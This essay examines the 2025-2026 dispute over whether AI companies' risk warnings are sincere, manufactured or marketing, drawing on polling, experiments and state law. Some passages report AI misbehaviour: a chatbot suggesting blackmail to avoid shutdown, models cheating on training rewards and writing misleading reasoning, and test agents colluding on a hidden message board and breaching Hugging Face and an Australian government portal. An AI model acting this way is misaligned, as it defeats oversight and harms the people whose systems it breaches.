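On 10 August Mark Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay that AsiaOne's *Zuckerberg manifesto sketches out Meta's ambitions for world-changing AI technology* (2026) summarises. He said he was surprised that so many AI developers' public statements were "so filled with doom", and did not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He distrusted the idea that AI is too dangerous for anyone but a few institutions to control, and thought it safer to give everyone access. He acknowledged that AI's challenges would probably be greater than any in living memory, but said that people had also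 feared being left behind by earlier technologies, and that each had left more people prosperous.

That record is some reason for optimism about jobs, but it provides little evidence about a technology that could act against its makers, because none of the earlier technologies could. Zuckerberg also has a commercial reason to prefer wide distribution, since Meta plans to offer AI agents to billions of people.

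A few days later Amodei answered a similar complaint from an investor, Gavin Baker. *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language news report, explains that Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for part of the backlash, especially against data centres, and wanted him to be a more positive advocate for his industry. Amodei replied that his writing had given about equal weight to risks and benefits. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he agreed that the public disliked AI but called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". Ordinary people, he wrote, had suspected for decades that companies and governments were "cooking up some new way to screw them over." He did not think a cheerful marketing campaign would help. He wrote that most people by then thought it deceptive to say that AI would cure cancer, and that "the thing that will work is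 actually curing cancer."

### How the messages fit the misperception claim

Some of these messages took one of the three forms of the misperception claim ("not proven", "overrated" or "stirred up"), and others took none.

| Date | Speaker | Message | Form of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | People could misuse the full GPT-2 | None; this was a warning |
| May 2023 | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | AI could cause extinction | None; this was a warning |
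| June 2023 | Andreessen | The alarm is a moral panic that nobody can test | "Not proven" and "stirred up" |
| 2024 | Investors opposed to SB 1047 | The dangers are theoretical | "Not proven" |
| 2024 | OpenAI, on SB 1047 | Congress should regulate, not California | None; this was about who should regulate |
| November 2025 | Sacks | Rich donors paid for the public's distrust | "Stirred up" |
| April 2026 | Lehane | "Doomers" encouraged violence | "Stirred up" |
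| August 2026 | Zuckerberg | People feared earlier technologies too, and prospered | "Overrated" |
| August 2026 | Amodei | People distrust companies that have not kept their promises | None; he blamed the companies |

The "stirred up" form is the most common, probably because it is awkward to call a danger imaginary when some of the most famous people in the field have signed a statement warning of it.

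Tobacco is a poor comparison for this part of the AI dispute. The case against cigarette companies is that executives told smokers something different from what their own chemists had concluded. AI companies' leaders warned about extinction in public, and nobody has produced memos showing that they privately knew it was certain or impossible. They also never agreed on a common line. Epidemiology cannot measure the chance of an extinction, while the evidence in 1953 concerned smokers who had already died.

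The comparison works better for harms that have already happened, such as chatbots that encouraged users to hurt themselves. A company could warn loudly about a distant catastrophe while keeping quiet about these harms, as Kayser-Bril suspects.

Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI, because there too the feared disaster was rare or had never occurred. The Reactor Safety Study team could look up how often pipes and pumps failed, but nobody has such records for the steps by which an AI system might escape human control, and developers replace their models every few months. Amodei also objects to treating the danger as a fixed probability, as though companies were rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their models. Reactor risk depended on developers' care too,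 but engineers who disagreed about a reactor could at least examine the same design.

### The case that the fear is manufactured and costly

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, made a more careful version of Sacks's argument. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he said he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he disagreed with them. He objected to groups that test messages to find which ones turn the public against AI. A British group had found that warnings about extinction largely failed but that people responded to warnings about warfare, the environment, job losses and harm to children. Ng expected campaigners to switch to those subjects. He also accused large AI companies of calling AI dangerous so they could block competing free models.

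The Philadelphia Inquirer found some support for his suspicion. AI safety groups had begun paying online creators, and one fellowship required 60% of its members' posts to be about AI's impact on society. Creators who earn money from attention also have a reason to choose the most frightening accurate wording. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI, told an audience in Berkeley that one of his videos had flopped at first. It was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", citing a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

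But the money does not explain what the public worries about. The donors paid for warnings about extinction, but a marketing group that now works on AI safety found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its concerns. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. For most of the past decade the donors also focused on universities and governments, and efforts to reach ordinary people are recent. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on creators. At that rate, it would take a century to match what Leading the Future had raised in under a year.

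Sacks cited as evidence a poll in which 83% of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reports that people in developing countries generally trust AI more, so the gap probably has more to do with attitudes to new technology in fast-growing economies than with American donors.

Ng's argument that fear does harm does not depend on who funded the fear. He wrote that oil companies had spent years making people afraid of nuclear power, and that the resulting air pollution had killed millions. He is right that coal is far deadlier than nuclear power, but blaming the fear for all those deaths goes too far. Most cancelled American plants failed for economic reasons, and oil companies were at most one source of the fear. We only know that people overrated the danger of reactors because reactors have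 run for decades. Ng may be right about AI, but we can't learn that in advance from the history of nuclear power. That history does show that unnecessary caution can kill people, and those who want to slow AI down should count that against their proposals.

### The case that the warnings are marketing

When an AI company warns that its product is dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. Axios describes the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely as an effective fundraising message. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described the warnings as part fundraising, part self-justification and probably a little ego.

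Altman joined in that spring, after Amodei repeated his fear of a serious employment crisis and Anthropic showed a new model to only a few selected partners. He called it "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Critics had said much the same about OpenAI when it held back GPT-2.

Kayser-Bril thinks the companies used an imaginary future danger to distract politicians from real ones. Until 2023, when governments discussed the risks of AI, they meant existing problems such as discrimination. Executives then called for a moratorium that none of them observed. By September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI law.

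The order of events fits this account, but the contents of the law do not. The Commission's 2021 proposal placed no special duties on developers of general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations in 2023, with extra duties for models that could cause large-scale harm. Talk of catastrophe therefore helped bring the leading companies under the law.

Andreessen and Sacks instead allege that the companies want strict rules because small rivals cannot afford to follow them. If so, OpenAI should have welcomed SB 1047, which applied only to models costing more than $100 million, but it opposed the bill. Its opposition fits better with Kayser-Bril's theory that a company gains from talking about regulation but loses when it is regulated. Anthropic's cautious support for the bill fits Sacks's theory better, but it would also make sense if Anthropic meant what it said.

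By November 2026, Amodei was asking for federal rules that states could exceed, and he did not want compliance with them to protect AI companies from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Companies seeking comfortable rules usually ask for the opposite on both points. Anthropic would probably still gain some advantage, because large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones.

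None of this shows whether the warnings are true, because a warning can be both true and profitable, as Philip Morris International's warnings about cigarettes are.

### The case that warnings are sincere and owed to the public

Most of the people who warn about AI began doing so before they had AI products to sell. Amodei was writing about AI's dangers in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about them. The Oregon psychologists found that people object most to risks they did not choose and cannot control, and nobody outside the AI companies chose the risks of AI. If developers believe they are exposing everyone to a serious danger, they should tell people, whatever that does to the industry's reputation.

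Amodei also thinks that publishing detailed analyses of risk helps the public and governments supervise companies. Paul Keary, who runs the consulting firm Teneo, told Axios that frankness from chief executives could partly make up for slow American regulation. Tobacco companies were not frank with regulators, who spent decades looking for facts the companies already had.

Warnings about AI can be sincere and still be wrong. The Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. They think the forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is. The extinction statement did not say the danger was imminent, so an expert could have signed it and still reject the viral videos.

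Zuckerberg's question about why anyone would rush to build something so dangerous is harder to answer. Amodei replies that other companies and authoritarian governments would build it anyway, and that a careful company near the front can push the others towards better practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often adopt the practice. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

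Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks superintelligent AI could easily kill everyone, considers this a bad bargain. He thinks Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as safety, and that its safety standards are "still woefully inadequate". Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, said many people in AI safety risked becoming too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them. These critics believe the warnings but think the companies do not act accordingly.

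### The case that the fault lies in conduct

Amodei's August posts blamed the backlash on what companies had done. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, noted that Amodei wrote them weeks before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. Admitting failure is an unusual way to attract investors, which makes the admission more credible. He was also defending himself, because he has no reason to stop issuing warnings if the backlash comes from distrust of companies.

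His explanation fits much of what researchers have found since the 1990s. In the focus groups on genetically modified food, people drew on what companies and governments had done before, and better advertising would not have changed that. But he may be underestimating his own part. The extinction warnings may have had little effect on the public, but he has also warned repeatedly about mass unemployment, which the public does fear. People who dislike AI after hearing the head of an AI company say it will take their jobs have not misperceived anything.

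J.B. Branch, who works on AI policy at the consumer group Public Citizen, accuses AI companies of training their models on people's work without permission, laying off staff while predicting more layoffs, and resisting regulation until it suited them to sound responsible. He thinks they see a lack of accountability as "a serious public relations problem". He doesn't expect the companies' education and work programmes to restore trust. Meta is setting up an academy to train tradespeople to build data centres, Anthropic is placing young people in nonprofits, and OpenAI and Microsoft are training teachers to use AI.

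Amodei and Branch disagree about the remedy. Curing cancer would show that AI can do good, and Starr was probably right that people accept more danger from a technology that benefits them. But a cure would not give artists a say in how companies use their work or settle who is responsible when an AI system does harm. People asked very similar questions about GM crops, which were also supposed to help feed the hungry. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, complains that executives treat trust as a mood that a little showmanship can fix. This criticism is unfair to Amodei's post, which rejected that approach, although Anthropic had begun running its own commercial the month before.

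### The lesson from airlines

Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argued that an industry should not talk about its own dangers at all, and that Amodei reminds people AI might be unsafe each time he calls Anthropic the safe AI company. By the 1930s, according to research by the historian Richard Popp that she cites, airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, because each might make readers think of a crash. Airlines have since turned even the compulsory safety briefing into a comic film or a song.

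Pan Am broke the rule in the 1980s, when it advertised the security of its flights during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

Pan Am's mistake was to reassure people about inadequate security. In 1992 an American jury found the airline guilty of wilful misconduct over its handling of baggage. Pan Am was more like the British ministers who vouched for beef than like a company that warns about its own product. The experiments on COVID-19 vaccines suggest that an honest warning would have lost Pan Am some bookings but protected its reputation afterwards.

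Airlines can also leave danger out of their advertisements because others discuss it publicly. Government investigators publish reports on crashes, regulators can ground a fleet, and anyone can look up how rarely airliners crash. AI companies have no comparable system. If they stopped mentioning risks, the public would lose one of its few sources of information about models that only the companies have seen. Japan's power companies avoided mentioning danger to the Japanese public for decades, and this made them slower to prepare for the 2011 tsunami.

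Gioino's argument is still good marketing advice. A company that constantly advertises its own safety gives people a standard to judge it by and may lead them to wonder about the danger. Anthropic could publish its risk assessments without using safety as a brand.

### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for the leading companies to slow down. Altman and Musk backed him (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down without expecting anything in return. He wrote that they should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or for an approval process that would replace ordinary product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic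 and OpenAI to slow down*). He argued that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it.

Companies that jointly agree to produce less are acting like a cartel, however good their reasons, and Sacks was right to ask who would check those reasons. But the difficulty with his proposal is that a company that slows down alone may only give the lead to a less careful rival, and antitrust law discourages the two from making a deal.

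Sacks also repeated the misperception claim, telling CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation had set off the new calls for reform, and Sacks suggested it was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

Concern about risk inside the companies seemed sincere. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be made safe for the public. Her more than two dozen sources gave two main reasons. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers had also relied on reading the reasoning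 a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models increasingly leave out steps or write a misleading version. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

These sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist, so the report cannot show how common their view is. Even so, it is the reverse of what the tobacco archives showed. If the public warnings were only marketing, staff should be calmer in private than their executives are in public, but these employees were more alarmed. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

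Six days later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had done something close to what Sacks had suggested. It had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and protect it from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he also said the lead over Chinese models was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it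 to help build better ones.

Delaying training is better evidence of a company's sincerity than publishing an essay, because the company gives something up by delaying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a company is equally likely to believe its warnings or to use them as marketing. Both kinds of company issue warnings, so another warning shouldn't change the listener's estimate. If 40% of the sincere companies would delay training and only 10% of the others would, a delay should raise the listener's estimate that the company is sincere from 50% to 80%.

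The second figure may be too low. Protecting a model from thieves also serves shareholders, and Anthropic had joined the stock market less than two weeks earlier, when a reputation for prudence was valuable. Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders also cannot see how far along the next model was, or what the company would otherwise have done in those six weeks. Amodei said that Anthropic would postpone training again if necessary. The company has begun giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and they would be better placed than the public to judge whether another delay was needed.

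## What the public believes about AI, which warnings it credits, and what lawmakers did, 2025 and 2026

When Amodei announced the training delay, most Americans did not know who he was. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), by Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressive campaigners, reported that 83% of people polled in early October 2026 were unfamiliar with him and 65% with Altman. If these executives have changed public opinion, it has mostly been through news reports read by people who don't recognise their names. Pollsters have measured fairly well how much Americans worry about AI, but they know much less about why.

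### The trend in concern

The longest series of polls is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited, compared with 37% and 18% in 2021.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The 2021 question differed slightly because it first described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech. This probably made little difference, since the 2022 survey used the current wording and found almost the same level of concern.

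| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Aged 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT was two weeks old when that period began, and the open letter calling for a pause and the extinction statement both appeared during it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023. So most people who became more concerned that year were probably reacting to what they had read or heard, which included the warnings but also stories about cheating students, faked images and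 lost jobs.

Overall concern has barely changed since 2023, although the warnings have grown louder. It rose 13 points among people under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Worry about work may explain the rise among younger people, as 73% of those under 30 now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024.

### Trust in the companies and their leaders

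Gottfried's team surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Over the same period, the share who used chatbots rose from 33% to 49%. As with e-cigarettes, distrust of the makers did not stop people from using the product.

The overall share lacking confidence stayed at 59%, but the parties diverged. Republicans and Democrats were equally doubtful in 2024, but by 2026 the share lacking confidence had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI shifted the same way after Donald Trump returned to office. Some of what pollsters record as trust in AI companies may therefore reflect people's opinions of the politicians those companies get along with.

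In June Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over, which the polling firm YouGov conducted for it in late 2025. It found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used. The figure was 20% for both the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts. The word "independent" probably raised the experts' figure, but Anthropic had no obvious reason to make AI companies look worse than they are.

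Individual executives do no better. In November 2026, 33% of Americans had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's interest, the lowest figure for any group in the survey (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*). In a poll for CNBC, the research firm Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. About 70% chose "don't trust" for each of Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%.

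More than three in four young people surveyed did not trust Amodei, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Young people may know him better than the rest of the public does, but so many are unlikely to have formed a view of him personally. Many were probably judging him as they would any technology boss.

### Experts and the public

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts. Both groups answered in 2024:

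| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Highly concerned that people will get inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

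The first three rows look like the old gap between engineers and the public over nuclear power. But the experts in this survey had written papers for, or presented at, at least one of 21 AI conferences, so most of them work on the technology and stand to gain from it. The researchers could not weight the answers to match the profession, because nobody knows its exact make-up. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect, and a gap that large is hard to explain by knowledge of the subject.

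The experts' optimism about the next 20 years does not show that the public is wrong, because nobody can check that forecast yet. The two groups agreed about faults that people can observe today, such as false answers and bias. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Anthropic published in October 2026, found that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, compared with 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and notes that the two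 groups largely agreed about what AI can do now.

The public expected AI to change less than Anthropic's staff did, which reverses the usual misperception claim. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. If the public came to share the staff's view of what AI will do, it would probably worry more about jobs. These results only compare people at one moment, and someone who doubted that AI would advance quickly would be less likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. Still, they give companies little reason to hope that better information will calm the public.

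### Other countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries where researchers asked the same question than in the United States. Only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited in 2025, compared with about half of Americans, Italians and Australians. South Korea is a rich country, so optimism in fast-growing economies cannot fully explain these differences.

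Worry about AI in Italy and Australia is also hard to blame on American campaigners or chief executives, though news about both reaches other countries. A comparison of 25 countries can't settle the cause, because they differ in too many other ways. In Europe, as in the United States, people also distrust the executives who promote AI, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026).

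### What might explain the distrust

In the YouGov survey, 64% of Americans were worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common worry nationally and in every state. The next most common were becoming unable to think without AI (56%) and misinformation (52%). The survey counted anyone above the lowest point on a five-point scale as worried, so these totals include a lot of mild concern, and the ranking is more informative than the percentages. People can fear for their jobs without distrusting AI companies, and the survey does not show whether the fear caused the distrust.

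Data centres are a newer grievance. In the Generation Lab poll, 60% of young adults wanted the industry to slow down its building. These polls don't compare people who live near a planned data centre with similar people who don't, which would be a useful test. Surveys in Nevada made that comparison for nuclear waste.

People who use AI tend to worry less about it. In the YouGov survey, 54% of those who used AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. Using AI may not be the reason, since people who like new technology are also more likely to adopt it early.

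The pattern reverses among people who already use AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that the Claude users who reported the biggest gains in speed were more concerned about losing their jobs, perhaps because they had watched the software do part of their work. Many of these users saw benefits in AI and also worried about it, as Europeans did with GM crops. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* quotes an Israeli lawyer who uses AI to review contracts and fears losing the ability to read without it.

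Using AI often doesn't seem to make people want rules less, either. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than other Americans did, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of Americans overall.

People may also be judging AI companies by what they remember of other technology companies. Navigator Research published ratings of four executives that help to test this. Zuckerberg and Musk looked far more unpopular than Altman and Amodei, but mainly because more people had heard of them:

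| Executive | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unfavourable, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 36% | 56% | 61% |
| Sam Altman | 13% | 22% | 63% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 27% | 53% | 66% |
| Dario Amodei | 6% | 12% | 67% |

The last column is almost the same for all four. Zuckerberg complained about doom-laden statements and Amodei is the best-known source of them, yet people who know of the two men dislike them about equally. Amodei would be clearly less popular than Zuckerberg if warnings were the main reason for the distrust, and clearly more popular if frankness earned trust. People seem to apply a general view of technology bosses to each of them. But few respondents had an opinion of Amodei, so his figure could be off by several points, and people who follow AI closely enough to know his name are unusual.

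The timing points the same way. Americans' opinion of technology companies had already worsened sharply by 2019, before most people had used a chatbot.

None of these surveys can separate the five explanations, because each measures worries and trust at a single moment. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could check whether the members who lost confidence after an event were the ones who had heard about it, but the results published so far give only totals.

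### Which warnings people believe

In September 2026, after Amodei and others called for a slowdown, several polls asked Americans whether AI could wipe out humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. In another poll, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) interpreted a Politico poll from the same week as a sign that most Americans believed what AI leaders were telling them.

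"Terrified" overstates what the polls show. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by people who work for advocacy groups and campaign firms, reports that around 60% of people had already told various pollsters they were concerned about losing control of AI. The September figures are higher, but the questions were different, and a question that mentions the end of humanity invites concern. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in October, after a summer of incidents and a month of warnings. The two polls came from different organisations, but there is no sign of a jump.

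People who say they are concerned about extinction also seldom put it first. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded from his university's poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. In the YouGov survey, more people worried about crime, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Navigator's respondents were most concerned about criminals using AI for cyberattacks (75%) and about fake content (72%).

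Americans therefore seem to accept the extinction warning when a pollster reads it to them but rarely think about it otherwise. Most want to slow AI's development without stopping it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, and are optimistic about what it will do for science.

### Experiments on AI warnings

Kayser-Bril criticized the companies because talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such talk has that effect on ordinary readers. In three experiments published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed randomly chosen groups news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits.

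Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about the immediate harms whichever headlines they had read. So the extinction warnings have probably not distracted the public. But the researchers measured people's views only minutes after they had read a few headlines, and Kayser-Bril was writing about politicians, who have time to pass only so many laws.

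Trippenbach and colleagues tested warnings about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to move them to act. Warnings about extinction did worst in every demographic group. Drawing on earlier psychological research, they suggest this is because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported on Adam Raine, a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

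The researchers recommend that campaigners talk about the subjects that work, a switch Andrew Ng expected and objected to. The researchers' test cannot show that people disbelieved the extinction messages. Someone can believe that AI might end the world and still do nothing, because there is no obvious way to respond, whereas a parent worried about a chatbot can take away a phone or write to a legislator.

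Warnings inside the products are instead meant to help people decide when to rely on them. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to one of five versions of a warning about using chatbots for health questions. One group saw only the usual short disclaimer. The other four read a series of cards describing the risks, either in general or for health in particular, and either with or without an explanation of why chatbots make such errors.

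The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, so about 67% of the people who saw only the disclaimer trusted chatbots more than a typical reader of the cards did. Cards about health lowered it further. But readers overall were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Those who knew more about AI did become more confident, while those who knew less just trusted chatbots less. People still preferred a chatbot to a web search for emotional companionship, whatever they had read.

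The researchers measured participants' knowledge of AI with only two questions. The group with the short disclaimer also had less to read, so some of the detailed warning's effect may come from spending several minutes thinking about risks. The result still helps explain why an honest, detailed warning can be of little use. People learned from it that chatbots make mistakes, but they needed to know which answers to check.

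Researchers do not yet seem to have tested whether people believe an AI company's warning less because the company profits from AI. A direct test would show several groups the same warning, each under a different name, such as Anthropic, a rival that sells similar models or a university. Half of each group would also read that the company could gain customers or investors from the warning. The charge of "fear-based marketing" so far rests on guesses about how listeners think, which such an experiment could replace with measurements. The nearest evidence is from tobacco, where Britons trusted a foundation's science somewhat less after they learned that Philip Morris International paid for it. The cases differ, though, because a tobacco company that funds research is hoping to look less harmful, which is not what an AI company hopes for when it warns of catastrophe.

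### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, companies' assurances that they could control their models had rarely been tested in public. In July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

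OpenAI then began to publish other cases. By mid-October it had described 19 in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In one, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported. Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In July one of its models submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report it.

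These incidents undermine the reassurance that test agents stay where their developers put them, and support the companies' warnings that models may do things nobody asked for. OpenAI published its list of 19 embarrassing cases voluntarily, and tobacco companies never published anything like it. But OpenAI chose when to publish the list and what to include, so outsiders cannot tell how many cases are missing. Because of its delay, Australian officials also lost three months in which they could have checked their own systems.

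Public warnings about AI catastrophe come from a handful of companies, and most large companies say much less about AI's risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none. Among companies that build general-purpose models, 85% acknowledged that AI may discriminate, and 15% acknowledged that a model may pursue aims its makers did not intend. Few of the 200 build such models, so these two percentages come from a small number of companies. The sample did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not publicly traded at the time.

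There is little evidence on whether the disclosures raised or lowered trust. Pew last asked about confidence in AI companies in February, before the incidents. Ludwig's figure of 33% for technology leaders dates from November, but there is no figure from before July to compare it with.

In Navigator's polling, the only before-and-after comparison so far, the share of Americans who viewed AI favourably rose from 42% in September to 46% in early October, while the unfavourable share fell from 51% to 45%. This happened although OpenAI's cases and Amodei's call for a slowdown had both been in the news. It would be wrong to credit the companies' openness for the change. Net favourability rose by 16 points among Republicans and by 22 among men over 55. Some older Republicans may have been following President Trump, who a few weeks earlier had held a summit with technology executives and argued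 that AI companies should "self-regulate", although 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the summit. Results for small groups in polls also swing a lot by chance.

The experiments on vaccines suggest that disclosure should help a company later, when worse news arrives and it has not promised otherwise. The Australian case suggests that this benefit depends on how quickly the company discloses, because a government that learns of a breach three months late has reason to wonder what else it hasn't been told.

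### State laws and the attempt to override them

In September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a narrower California law, SB 53. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest rules are for those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise concerns and allows the state to fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

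California's SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. It took a federal racketeering trial to impose a similar ban on tobacco companies.

The reporting rule would probably not have covered the breach in Australia, because the law defines serious incidents mostly as deaths, injuries, stolen models and catastrophic risks. Officials in other countries still depend on companies' willingness to tell them.

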